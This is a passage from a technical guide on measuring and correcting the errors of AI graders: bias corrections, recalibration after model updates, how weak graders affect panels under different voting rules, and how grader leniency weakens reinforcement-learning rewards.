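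The table compares 95% margins of error when a grader has scored 5,000 items and people have labelled 200. The labelled items are 100 good and 100 bad items for the Rogan–Gladen correction, and a random sample for the other two methods. The strong grader has the rates estimated earlier for GPT-4 Turbo on trivia questions.

| Grader | True share of good items | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered |
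|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25) | 92.5% | ±3.7 points | ±17 | ±3.5 |
| Weak (TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25) | 50% | ±6.9 | ±23 | ±6.6 |
| Strong (TPR 0.96, TNR 0.91) | 92.5% | ±3.7 | ±4.2 | ±2.5 |
| Strong (TPR 0.96, TNR 0.91) | 50% | ±6.9 | ±4.2 | ±3.6 |

With the weak grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction is much worse than using the human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem, but adding 5,000 of the weak grader's verdicts to 200 human labels barely improves the estimate.

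For graders whose TPR and TNR are equal, Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for the correction to beat human labels alone. J must be at least 0.71, however many items the grader scores, and at a J of 0.8 the correction is better only if between 17% and 83% of the work is good. None of the seven graders they checked on pairs of chatbot replies met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval.

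*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds prediction-powered inference more efficient for pass-or-fail verdicts. But the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of good work differs between the labelled items and the items being assessed, as it would if someone had collected errors on purpose for the labelled set. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, prediction-powered inference was biased in that situation.

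### When error rates differ between systems

The Rogan–Gladen correction lets a team label one system's work and reuse the grader's error rates for the next system. This saves a lot of labelling, but it fails if the grader detects one system's mistakes more reliably than another's. Fiedler tested this on biology questions, with Gemma 4 31B grading answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The grader's J was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Gemma 3 was actually the more accurate model, by 4.8 points.

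| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates, twice the labels | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| Prediction-powered | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |
| Prediction-powered, twice the labels | +13.3 | +8.2 to +18.5 |

Sharing error rates across the models nearly doubled Qwen's false lead, from 11.5 to 21.8 points, and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Prediction-powered inference identified the right winner but overstated the lead, and with more labels its interval excluded the true value. With a J of 0.18 for one of the models, no method gave a good answer.

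Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check catches the biology case, but a small bias can remain after correction and determine the result when two systems are nearly equal. On mathematics questions, the same grader's J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, a difference well within chance. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

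### Three other methods

Three more complex approaches also combine human labels with many AI verdicts. They differ mainly in what they assume about the grader's errors.

| Method | What people label | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Regression across graders and systems | All the work of several systems | Each grader's TPR and TNR, from one system to the next |
| Maximum likelihood with bounds | A random sample of one system's work | TPR and TNR between the labelled and unlabelled work of that system |
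| Bayesian models of scores | Some work from every system compared | Each grader's leniency, from one system to the next, unless the model has an extra term |

Jain and colleagues' regression applies the pass-rate formula to many graders and systems at once. Their 14 graders each scored 14 systems, which gives 196 pass rates. The regression uses these to estimate 42 unknowns: the share of good feedback for each system, and a TPR and TNR for each grader. The pass rates alone can't determine the true shares, so a penalty keeps the estimates close to the values that human labels give for the labelled systems. The penalty weights the TNR most heavily.

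Without any labels, the largest error among the systems was 15.8 percentage points. With five labelled systems, the error fell to 1.2 points on average. People had labelled only six systems, so each test with five left one to predict. Five of the six had between 92.8% and 95.4% good feedback. Ignoring the graders and guessing the median of the other five systems would have given an average error of 1.8 points. The regression beats that guess, but it still needs a test on systems that vary more in quality. Jain and colleagues call constant error rates a strong assumption, and note that a grader's ability to spot a mistake may depend on the type of mistake or on the system that made it.

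In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a grader's error rates separately for each system. They look for the combination of quality, TPR and TNR that makes the system's labelled and unlabelled verdicts most probable, while keeping TPR and TNR within bounds set by the labels. If a grader rejected 5 of 20 labelled bad items, its TNR would have to lie between about 0.17 and 0.38. If it rejected 50 of 200, the range would narrow to between 0.22 and 0.29.

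The bounds stop a small sample from producing implausible estimates, but they add some bias when the true rate falls outside them. They come from 75% intervals, so this will happen fairly often. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with competing methods, or about 5% in the typical error. A second version splits the items by the grader's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, or 16% in the typical error. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. They are useful but modest, and are unlikely to make a grader with a J near zero usable.

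The third approach handles scores on a scale. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, assess the grader and the system in one model, in which the chance of each score depends on a hidden value:

hidden value = overall average + grader's effect + system's effect

The grader's effect is much like severity in a Rasch model. If people and an AI grader have scored the same work, the model estimates how lenient the grader is and which system is better, with an uncertainty range for each. The model pools information across graders of the same type, so an AI grader with few scores gets an estimate closer to the average AI grader's. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short guide to this approach, notes that similar models can handle pass-or-fail verdicts and counts of mistakes.

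The basic model assumes that the grader is equally lenient to every system. Adding a term for each pair of grader and system relaxes this assumption and can show whether a grader favours its own model family. But people have to score work from both systems being compared, because otherwise favouritism and a real difference in quality can't be told apart. A non-discriminating grader would also seem to favour the worse system, since it gives similar scores to systems that people score differently. All of Dubois and colleagues' worked examples use simulated data, so they show what the models can express but not how well they perform on real graders.

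### Calibrating scores on a scale

Sunkavalli tested how much human scores can improve an AI grader's marks on the Portuguese essays. For each of 200 random splits, Sunkavalli calibrated each grader on some anchor essays and then measured its error on 400 others. The errors are root-mean-square errors on the 1,000-point scale, so large misses get extra weight.

| Calibration | Anchor essays | Average error |
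|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant shift | 10 | 167 |
| Constant shift | 30 | 162 |
| Constant shift | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Matching percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Human labels on ten essays were enough to get most of the possible improvement. A straight-line correction, which can stretch the scores as well as shift them, did slightly better than a constant shift, but the difference could be due to chance.

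The graders' correlations with the human scores explain why the error stopped falling. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points. A straight line fitted to scores with a correlation of r leaves an error of 180 × √(1 − r²), which is 154 points for a correlation of 0.52, about the middle of the graders' range. More anchor essays can't lower that figure. Giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of 180, so the uncalibrated graders were less accurate than a constant, and the calibrated ones were only modestly better. (Some of the remaining error belongs to the human scores.)

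Calibration can also change which grader looks best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error, at 243 points, but much of that came from a consistent severity of 189 points. Removing that severity leaves an error of √(243² − 189²), or about 153. Llama 3.3 had an error of 183 and a leniency of only 30, so the same correction leaves about 181. After correction, Claude, the harshest grader, is slightly more accurate than the others, and Llama, whose average was close to the human average, is the least accurate.

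With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays had a passing human score but a failing score from Nova Lite. Shifting Nova Lite's scores based on 100 anchor essays reduced this share to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

A shift can't restore missing discrimination, because items with equal scores stay tied after any conversion. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) report that when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a grader of research proposals, 93% of its scores were the same. Its average had also moved towards leniency, and a shift would have corrected the average but left the ties in place.

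The lost information still appeared elsewhere in the model's output. Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Rewording the scoring prompt widened the spread of scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points, but this was still at least 42% below the old version's spread. For a grader like this, trying a new prompt or counting the defects it finds makes more sense than recalibrating its scores.

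### Rechecking after an update

A calibration applies to one version of a model, and providers replace versions often. The table shows the shifts between Sunkavalli's five pairs of versions.

| Change | Shift in average score, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

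The direction isn't predictable even within one model family. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points with no change in the students' writing. Recalibrating the new version on 100 essays would remove this drop on average, with a remaining error of no more than about 13 points in most cases.

Detecting such a shift takes fewer essays than correcting for it, and no new human scores. The team gives the same anchor essays to both versions of the grader and tests whether the average difference in score is zero. Differences in quality between the essays cancel out, so even a small set can reveal a shift. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the fifth, a 19-point shift, needed about 100. An 80% chance of detecting a shift of d points takes roughly 8(s/d)² essays, where s is the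 standard deviation of the differences. In Sunkavalli's data, s was between 47 and 104 points.

Tracking agreement with human scores was less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected the largest shift only 77% of the time, and it couldn't show whether the new version was harsher or milder. It is also wise to save the old version's scores on the anchor essays in advance, because that version can become unavailable. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account partway through the study.

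A change in average score is only one possible problem. Zhang and Yang propose asking three questions in order, using about 200 model calls on a set of anchor items.

| Question | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new version still tell good from bad? | More than half the scores are the same, or sound and flawed items score less than 0.3 standard deviations apart | Don't use it |
| Does it rank items differently? | The two versions' rankings agree less than repeated runs of either version | Score everything again, or keep the old version |
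| Has only its severity changed? | More than 10% of items cross the pass mark | Recalibrate |

Comparing the rankings with repeated runs is important because a grader's rankings also vary from run to run. In the three open-weight model updates that Zhang and Yang studied, 37% to 59% of the top-rated proposals changed. Random variation accounted for much of this, and the update itself added 12 to 35 percentage points.

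The change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 shows why the ranking needs to be checked separately from the average score. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and strong ones 0.43 higher. The average across all proposals changed by only 0.11, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so these values are reasonable starting points rather than tested rules. The choice of anchor items also matters. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the ordinary proposals crossed the pass mark. The check correctly showed that recalibration was needed but underestimated the change, perhaps because many of the anchors were clearly sound or clearly flawed. Recalibrating reduced the share of ordinary proposals that crossed the mark from 33% to 19%.

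A new version isn't necessarily a better grader either. Yang and colleagues compared successive MiniMax releases on pairs of answers and found no reliable change in accuracy in any of nine tests. A grader also needs rechecking after its prompt changes. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell a change in the grader from a change in the system it grades, uses a change of model and a stricter scoring prompt as its two test cases.

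### What to report about a grader

Chehbouni and colleagues list 45 questions for anyone who publishes results from an AI grader, and Fiedler and Yang and colleagues offer shorter lists. For judging whether a grader is lenient or non-discriminating, the most useful details are these:

- the exact model version, the date of use, the full prompt and the scale
- the number of good and bad items that people labelled, how the team chose them, and any weights
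- who did the labelling, how often they agreed, and how they settled disagreements
- the TPR, TNR and J for each system, with confidence intervals, or for scores on a scale, the signed bias, the correlation with human scores and the share of the most common score
- both the raw and the corrected results, the correction used, and whether the systems shared error rates
- how many of the grader's outputs were unusable and what happened to them
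- the date of the last recheck on anchor items, and what would lead the team to recalibrate or retire the grader.

Unusable outputs belong on the list because they are common and a default rule can count them as verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of the graders' verdicts were missing or didn't match the required format. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. The researchers hadn't logged how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the result it explained.

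Confidence intervals for J show when a result can't support a firm conclusion. Fiedler advises against trying several corrections and keeping the most favourable one. If J is low, or clearly differs between two systems, it is better to make a weaker claim or collect more human labels.

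## What does a weak grader do to a panel, and should it be removed?

A weak grader can be nearly harmless under one rule for combining a panel's scores and do serious damage under another. Verga and colleagues made panels popular in 2024 with their "Panel of LLM Evaluators" (PoLL), which averages the scores of several smaller models from different developers. Epstein (2026) notes in *Thumb on the scale* that PoLL showed less bias than a single large grader and agreed more closely with people. Other panels take the median, hold a majority vote, let a few rejections decide the outcome, or give some graders more weight.

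### Averages and medians

If two good graders share a panel with one that gives every item a 9, the panel's average is two-thirds of the good graders' average, plus 3. The items rank as they would with the two good graders alone, but the gaps between their average scores shrink by a third.

The constant grader also moves items across the pass mark. If one of k graders always gives a score of c, an item reaches a pass mark of p when the other graders' average is at least

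(kp − c)/(k − 1)

Suppose a panel has three graders, the pass mark is an average of 6, and one grader gives every item a 9. The two good graders then need to average only 4.5 for an item to pass. In a panel of five, the other four need to average 5.25. A constant grader can also make the panel too strict. If it gave every item a 5, the two good graders in the panel of three would have to average 6.5. Removing the constant grader works as well as adjusting the pass mark.

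Random scores harm a panel's average more than constant scores do. The table shows the effect of adding a third grader to two whose scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality and whose errors are independent.

| Third grader | Correlation of the panel's average with quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Another good grader | 0.92 |
| Same score for everything | 0.88 |
| Random scores, with half the good graders' spread | 0.85 |
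| Random scores, with the good graders' spread | 0.77 |
| A good grader with its scores reversed | 0.61 |

A panel whose third member grades fully at random does worse than one good grader alone. A grader's influence on the ranking grows with the spread of its scores, so averaging partly limits the harm from flat graders but not from erratic ones.

Some teams remove this protection by standardising, which means subtracting each grader's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A grader that gives nineteen 8s and one 7 has a standard deviation of only 0.22 points, so its single 7 becomes a score 4.4 standard deviations below average. If that 7 was arbitrary, it could give a good item a poor overall score.

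The median limits how far one extreme score can pull the result. The wargaming guidance that Epstein draws on recommends it for groups of fewer than about twenty people. But a constant grader can still bias the median. In a panel of three, a grader that always gives a 9 makes the median equal to the higher of the other two scores, as long as both are below 9. If the good graders' scores scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of one point, the median is about 0.56 points too high. The average would be 1.67 points too high for an item that deserves a 4. The median ranks the items slightly less well than the average, though, with a correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.88 for the graders in the table.

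### A robust average

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) extends the median to panels that score several criteria at once. Its method, RoPoLL, treats each grader's scores for an item as a point and finds the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It starts from the average, weights each grader by 1 divided by its distance from that average, recalculates the average with those weights, and repeats until the result settles. With only one criterion, this gives the ordinary median.

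A grader's scores can look normal individually but unusual in combination. Suppose the right scores on two five-point criteria are 2.5 and 2.5, and a faulty grader gives 0 and 5. The geometric median reduces that grader's weight because this pair of scores is far from the other graders' pairs.

The paper's main argument against the plain average is that one faulty grader can bias it without limit, however large the panel. The average's bias is

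(1/N) × Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y)

where N is the number of graders, αᵢ is how often grader i fails, μᵢ is its average score when it fails, and y is the right score. The proof makes μᵢ more extreme as the panel grows, so that a larger N never dilutes it. But most scales have a top and a bottom. On a scale from 0 to 4, one grader that always fails can bias the average of three graders by at most 1.33 points, and the average of ten by at most 0.4. A larger panel therefore does help when the number of faulty graders stays the same, though not when their share does.

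The most dramatic experimental result has the same weakness. Acharya and colleagues replaced some of the scores from a panel of three with wild values, many far outside the 0 to 4 scale. With 40% replaced, the average's root-mean-square error on one dataset was about 4,951, compared with 9.2 for RoPoLL. Even RoPoLL's error was more than twice the width of the scale. Rejecting any score outside the scale would be simpler and protect the panel better.

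RoPoLL's advantage was much smaller for faults that kept scores within the scale. When 30% of the scores became random mixtures of the lowest and highest values, RoPoLL's error was 1.18 points, 19% less than the plain average's error of about 1.45. When the faulty scores were all zeros or the reverse of the right scores, the two methods' errors differed by at most 0.3 points. The ordinary median, taken for each criterion separately, matched RoPoLL except on the random mixtures. Using RoPoLL as a precaution adds little error. With no added faults, its error was typically about 1% higher than the plain average's, and at most 6.4% higher.

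Some of the faults it protects against could be removed more simply by recording unreadable scores as missing. The software instead recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a grader's output, which happened for 0.6% of scores on one dataset, 3.4% on another, and up to 33% with the smallest model.

RoPoLL also can't correct leniency that most of the panel shares. It assumes graders are right on average when they aren't failing. If three graders all add two points, their median is two points too high.

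### Majority votes

A grader that approves everything does more harm in a small vote than in an average. In a majority vote among three graders, it supplies one of the two votes an item needs to pass, so the item passes if either of the other graders approves it. The table assumes that a sound grader has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8, and that errors are independent.

| Panel | Rule | Good items passed | Bad items passed | J |
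|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sound grader | its own verdict | 90% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Three sound graders | majority | 97% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Two sound graders and one that approves everything | majority | 99% | 36% | 0.63 |
| Three sound graders | one rejection fails an item | 73% | 1% | 0.72 |
| Two sound graders and one that approves everything | one rejection fails an item | 81% | 4% | 0.77 |

The panel with the useless member passes more than three times as many bad items as the sound panel, and its J is lower than that of one sound grader alone. A larger panel reduces the problem. In a panel of five that decides by majority, one such grader raises the share of bad items passed from 6% to 18%, but two raise it to 49%.

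The 36% figure depends on the two sound graders making independent errors. If they always pass the same bad items, the panel passes only 20% of them, but that is no better than either of the two would do alone.

When one rejection is enough to fail an item, a grader that approves everything has no effect on the result. The drawback of this rule is that each sound grader adds its own wrong rejections.

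### Letting a minority reject

A majority vote strengthens whichever verdict each grader is more likely to give. If every grader passes most bad items, adding more graders makes the vote more lenient. A majority vote of fourteen graders with a TNR of 0.25 and independent errors would reject only about 4% of bad items.

Jain and colleagues tested this with their 14 graders of code feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. That is higher than 4% because the graders tended to reject the same items, but far below the 53.5% that Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected alone.

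They then tried a "minority veto", which marks feedback as invalid when at least four of the 14 graders reject it. This raised the TNR to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%. If the graders' errors had been independent, the same rule would have caught about 48% of the invalid feedback.

The veto also had the advantage that missing verdicts hardly affected it, because it counted only actual rejections. The majority rule required eight "valid" votes, so a missing vote counted against the feedback. Its largest error in estimating a system's share of valid feedback was 14.8 percentage points. Repairing badly formatted verdicts cut the share of missing verdicts from 9.7% to 3.5% and the majority rule's largest error to 4.8 points. The veto's largest error after the repair was 2.8 points.

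The veto's estimates were accurate mainly because its wrong rejections and wrong approvals nearly cancelled out. It was worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at telling valid from invalid feedback, with a J of only 0.26 compared with 0.37. At the veto's error rates, the two kinds of mistake balance when 93.9% of the feedback is valid, which is close to the true share for five of the six labelled systems. If only 70% of a new system's feedback were valid and the error rates stayed the same, the veto's estimate would be about 88%.

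Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to set the threshold. They chose four because it gave the lowest error on systems that people had already labelled. On held-out systems, with the missing verdicts left unrepaired, the largest error was 4.4 points. Four may not be right for another panel, or for the same panel on a different task.

No threshold could have caught the 26% of invalid feedback that all 14 graders missed, so even a single-vote veto would have had a TNR of at most 74%. It would also have rejected up to 42% of the valid feedback, because the graders unanimously approved only 58% of it.

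### Weighted votes

A weighted vote can reduce a weak grader's influence without removing the grader. A common weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the grader's accuracy. This weight works for choosing between two answers when either is equally likely to be better, but it fails badly for pass-or-fail verdicts when most items are good. If 92.5% of items are good, a grader that approves everything is 92.5% accurate and gets a weight of 2.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy of about 82% on the code feedback gives it a weight of only 1.5.

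Separate weights for approvals and rejections, like the multipliers in the Dawid–Skene method, solve this problem. They give no influence to a grader that approves everything, and they let one rejection from the typical code-feedback grader outweigh seven approvals. If 14 such graders erred independently and 92.5% of the feedback was valid, the most accurate rule would be to reject any feedback that at least three graders rejected. This is close to the threshold of four that Jain and colleagues found using labels.

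### The case for removing weak graders

Weak graders can make even a large panel's vote less accurate. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) collected verdicts from dozens of graders on pairs of answers and ranked the graders by accuracy on half the pairs. The table shows how often different panels picked the right answer on the other half.

| Panel | JudgeBench (38 graders) | RewardBench (104 graders) |
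|---|---|---|
| All graders, majority vote | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| All graders, weighted by accuracy | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Three most accurate graders, weighted | 80.3% | 95.7% |
| Ten most accurate graders, weighted | 78.5% | 95.8% |

Weighting recovered some of the accuracy lost to the weak graders, but removing them recovered more. One likely reason is that the weights treat errors as independent, so a large group of similar weak graders has too much influence.

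### The case for keeping them

Li nevertheless argues against removal when the aim is to estimate how likely an answer is to be the better one, and not just to pick a winner. The theoretical part of the argument is sound. If graders err independently and we know their accuracies, each grader multiplies an upper limit on the panel's error rate by

√(1 − (2p − 1)²)

This factor is below 1 unless p is 0.5, so only a grader that performs at chance adds nothing. A grader that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the panel can reverse the weaker grader's verdicts. In this setting 2p − 1 is Youden's J, so the equivalent condition for pass-or-fail verdicts is a J of zero rather than an accuracy of 50%.

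However, a grader can add something and still not be worth running. The factor is 0.6 for a grader that is right 90% of the time and 0.9992 for one that is right 52% of the time, so it would take about 640 of the weaker graders to match one of the stronger. Teams also have to estimate accuracy from labels, and with 175 labelled pairs the standard error is nearly four percentage points. A grader at 52% could therefore easily appear to be below chance, and the panel would then reverse its verdicts even though they were slightly better than chance.

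Li's experimental evidence is harder to accept. After combining the votes, Li used labelled pairs to recalibrate the resulting probabilities. The table gives the log loss on the remaining pairs. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer), so lower is better.

| Benchmark | Five most accurate graders | All graders |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 0.007 | 0.006 |
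| RewardBench 2 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The full panel has the lower loss on all four benchmarks. But its loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench is surprising, because it means that the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%, while a majority of the same graders was right only 70.4% of the time.

Recalibration also raised the majority vote's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%, which should be impossible if either answer could be the right one. Recalibration uses only the share of graders that voted for answer 1, so it has to treat all pairs where 40% did so alike, even though answer 1 would be right in some of those pairs and wrong in others.

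The most likely explanation is that the data recorded the right answer as answer 1 in every pair. Li shuffled the order in which the added graders saw the answers, but then recorded whether each verdict was correct. If every label is 1, the labels can be predicted without any grader. Li limits probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so always giving answer 1 a probability of 99.9% would produce a loss of −ln(0.999), or about 0.001, lower than any figure in the table.

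Some of Li's more flexible recalibration methods did reach a loss of exactly 0.001 on all four benchmarks. Li attributes this to overfitting and notes that these methods had collapsed different scores into one. But a constant probability can achieve that loss only if all the labels are the same. Li's check with random labels gave a loss of about 0.7, as it should, but this check can't detect the problem because random labels aren't all the same.

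Li doesn't state how many labels were 1, so this is an inference. If it is correct, the losses measure how close each panel's formula came to "always answer 1", not the value of weak graders. The accuracies before recalibration are still valid because those voting rules treat the two answers alike, and these accuracies support removing weak graders. A better test would randomise which answer counts as answer 1 and report the loss of a constant 50% guess, which is 0.69.

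Even Li recommends removing graders whose verdicts are unreadable about 30% of the time or more, and graders whose accuracy is more than two standard errors below 50%. With 100 labels, the second rule removes graders below about 40% accuracy, although the theory implies reversing their verdicts instead.

### When an extra grader hurts

Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that extra graders can both help and harm a panel. Their method uses the probability that each grader gives to every possible score, and learns from human scores how much weight to give each grader on each item. In tests of six small open-weight models on ten combinations of dataset and scale, the panel's average rank correlation with human scores was 0.383 with learned weights and 0.304 with equal weights. The best single grader for each combination averaged 0.341, but chance could explain the difference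 between that and the learned panel's result.

On translations scored from 1 to 5, the learned panel's correlation was 0.038, while the best single grader reached 0.141. Keeping the best two graders, chosen on separate data, and retraining raised the panel's correlation to 0.165. Liu and colleagues identify Qwen2.5-7B as a harmful member, but the panel had already learned to give it almost no weight, so much of the gain may come from dropping other graders and retraining.

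JudgeMoE combines its graders' probabilities in a "log pool", which multiplies them instead of adding them, and this makes it easier for one grader to distort the panel's result. Suppose five graders each assign a probability of 60% to a score of 4 and 20% to a score of 2, while a sixth assigns 0.2% and 98%. The five together favour the 4 by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, but the sixth favours the 2 by a factor of 490, so the 2 wins. With a plain average of the probabilities, the 4 would win by 50% to 33%. A grader that is extremely confident in the same score for everything could therefore dominate a log pool, even though it wouldn't change the ranking in an ordinary average of scores.

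Adding a good grader can hurt too. On translations scored from 1 to 10, COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, had a correlation of 0.433 on its own. Adding it to a learned panel of three models lowered the panel's correlation from 0.247 to 0.162. An equal-weight pool that included COMET reached 0.393, so the problem was how the learned panel used COMET's scores. COMET alone still did best. Other additions helped, such as a measure of text similarity that raised the correlation for summaries from 0.646 to 0.670.

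Adding more versions of the same models did not help. When Liu and colleagues added four differently prompted versions of two existing graders, the average correlation between errors rose from 0.80 to 0.85, and the panel's correlation with human scores fell slightly, from 0.405 to 0.388.

### Testing a removal

These mixed results suggest comparing the panel with and without the suspect grader on items that weren't used to identify it. The overall pass rate is a poor basis for this comparison because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In Epstein's study, AI graders decided whether players' actions in a wargame succeeded, with the dice rolls held fixed. A panel of four changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook alone would have given, but the number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other.

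For pass-or-fail verdicts, people need to label only the items whose verdict changes when the grader is removed. Where the two panels agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those items can't affect which panel is more accurate. If removing a grader changes 40 verdicts and the smaller panel is right on 26 of them, the net gain is 12 items. But two equally accurate panels would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so a cautious team would label another batch. If errors on bad items matter more than errors on good ones, the team should count changes from pass to fail separately from changes from fail to pass.

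### What to do about each fault

The best response depends on what is wrong with the grader.

| Fault | What labelled items show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Scores are too high or too low by a steady amount, but the order is right | Keep it and correct the shift, or change its pass mark or prompt |
| Compressed | The order is right, but the gaps are too small | Keep it and stretch its scores, if repeated runs give a similar order |
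| Inverted | J or the correlation is clearly below zero | Look for a reversed scale or swapped labels, and reverse its verdicts only if the pattern holds on new items |
| Redundant | Its errors nearly match another grader's | Keep the better or cheaper one, or let the two share one vote |
| Empty of information | J or the correlation is close to zero, even on clearly bad items | Remove it, or try one new prompt and retest |

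The team needs to correct a shifted grader's scores before the panel votes, because voting discards the scores needed for the correction. If the grader gives only pass-or-fail verdicts, the main option is a new prompt. A stricter prompt can cause more wrong rejections, as the longest prompt did in the tests by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, so the team should measure both error rates again.

Stretching a compressed grader's scores to a wider range also enlarges its random errors. If its half-point differences change from run to run, averaging several runs before stretching the scores is safer.

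Redundant graders are easy to overlook because each may be good by itself. If three members of a panel of five always agree, they decide every majority vote, and the other two never affect the result.

Removing a grader for being uninformative requires testing it on enough bad items to rule out weak discrimination. With 100 good and 100 bad items, the typical code-feedback grader's J of 0.21 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09, so its J is clearly above zero. A grader like that shouldn't have an equal vote in a majority, but its rare rejections are worth counting.

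## What happens when a lenient grader trains or supervises other AI systems?

A lenient grader misleads people who read a report based on its scores. Its leniency also changes what the system does if a team uses the scores to train a model, choose the answer a user sees or decide which cases a person checks.

### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer earns a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. A common method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times, often eight, and compares each answer with the rest of its group:

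advantage = (reward − average reward in the group)/standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If a grader passes one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven have about −0.4. If all eight get the same score, whether 10 or 2, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

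A grader that adds two points to every score therefore does no harm, unless its scores reach the top of the scale. The harm comes from scoring right and wrong answers too similarly. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right and the grader is the typical one from the code-feedback study, with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25. Right answers receive an average reward of 0.96 and wrong ones 0.75, a gap of 0.21. The grader passes 81.3% of all answers, so the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.39 and the gap is about 0.54 standard deviations. With a perfect grader, the gap would be 2.18 standard deviations.

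The table repeats this for other shares of right answers, assuming that the grader's errors are random and independent and that each group has eight answers.

| Right answers | Reward gap: perfect grader | Reward gap: lenient grader | Groups with identical rewards: perfect | Groups with identical rewards: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 0.50 | 43% | 12% |
| 30% | 2.18 | 0.54 | 6% | 19% |
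| 70% | 2.18 | 0.69 | 6% | 42% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 0.88 | 43% | 60% |

On hard questions, the lenient grader leaves fewer groups of answers with identical rewards, but this isn't an advantage because most of the answers it passes are wrong. When only 10% of answers are right, about seven in eight of those it passes are wrong.

A finer scale can break some of the ties. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, with an AI grader checking each answer against a list of criteria. Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight of their set-ups. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, the finer scale produced a better model in seven of eight comparisons, even though it made the grader's verdicts less accurate. With a much weaker grader, it helped in only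 three of eight. Most of the differences were small, and another AI model scored the final results, so this is modest evidence for finer scales.

Sometimes the grader's score is only one part of the reward. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), the other part is whether a plan works when a program carries it out. The paper proves that in this case a constant grader score adds nothing to the ranking within a group, so training continues only on the other part of the reward.

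### Random wrong approvals

If a grader's wrong approvals are random, right answers still earn more on average, so training should go in the right direction, only more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this for a simplified version of GRPO. If p is the share of bad answers, then

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of bad answers falls if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and grows if J is negative. J/σ is the reward gap in the table, so with 30% right answers, the lenient grader would train the model at about a quarter of the speed of a perfect one.

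Slower learning can still mean a worse model, because training budgets are limited. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that in the code-generation experiments from *Rate or Fate?*, a model trained with an accurate reward scored 20.8. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong approvals, so wrong approvals seem somewhat more harmful at the same J.

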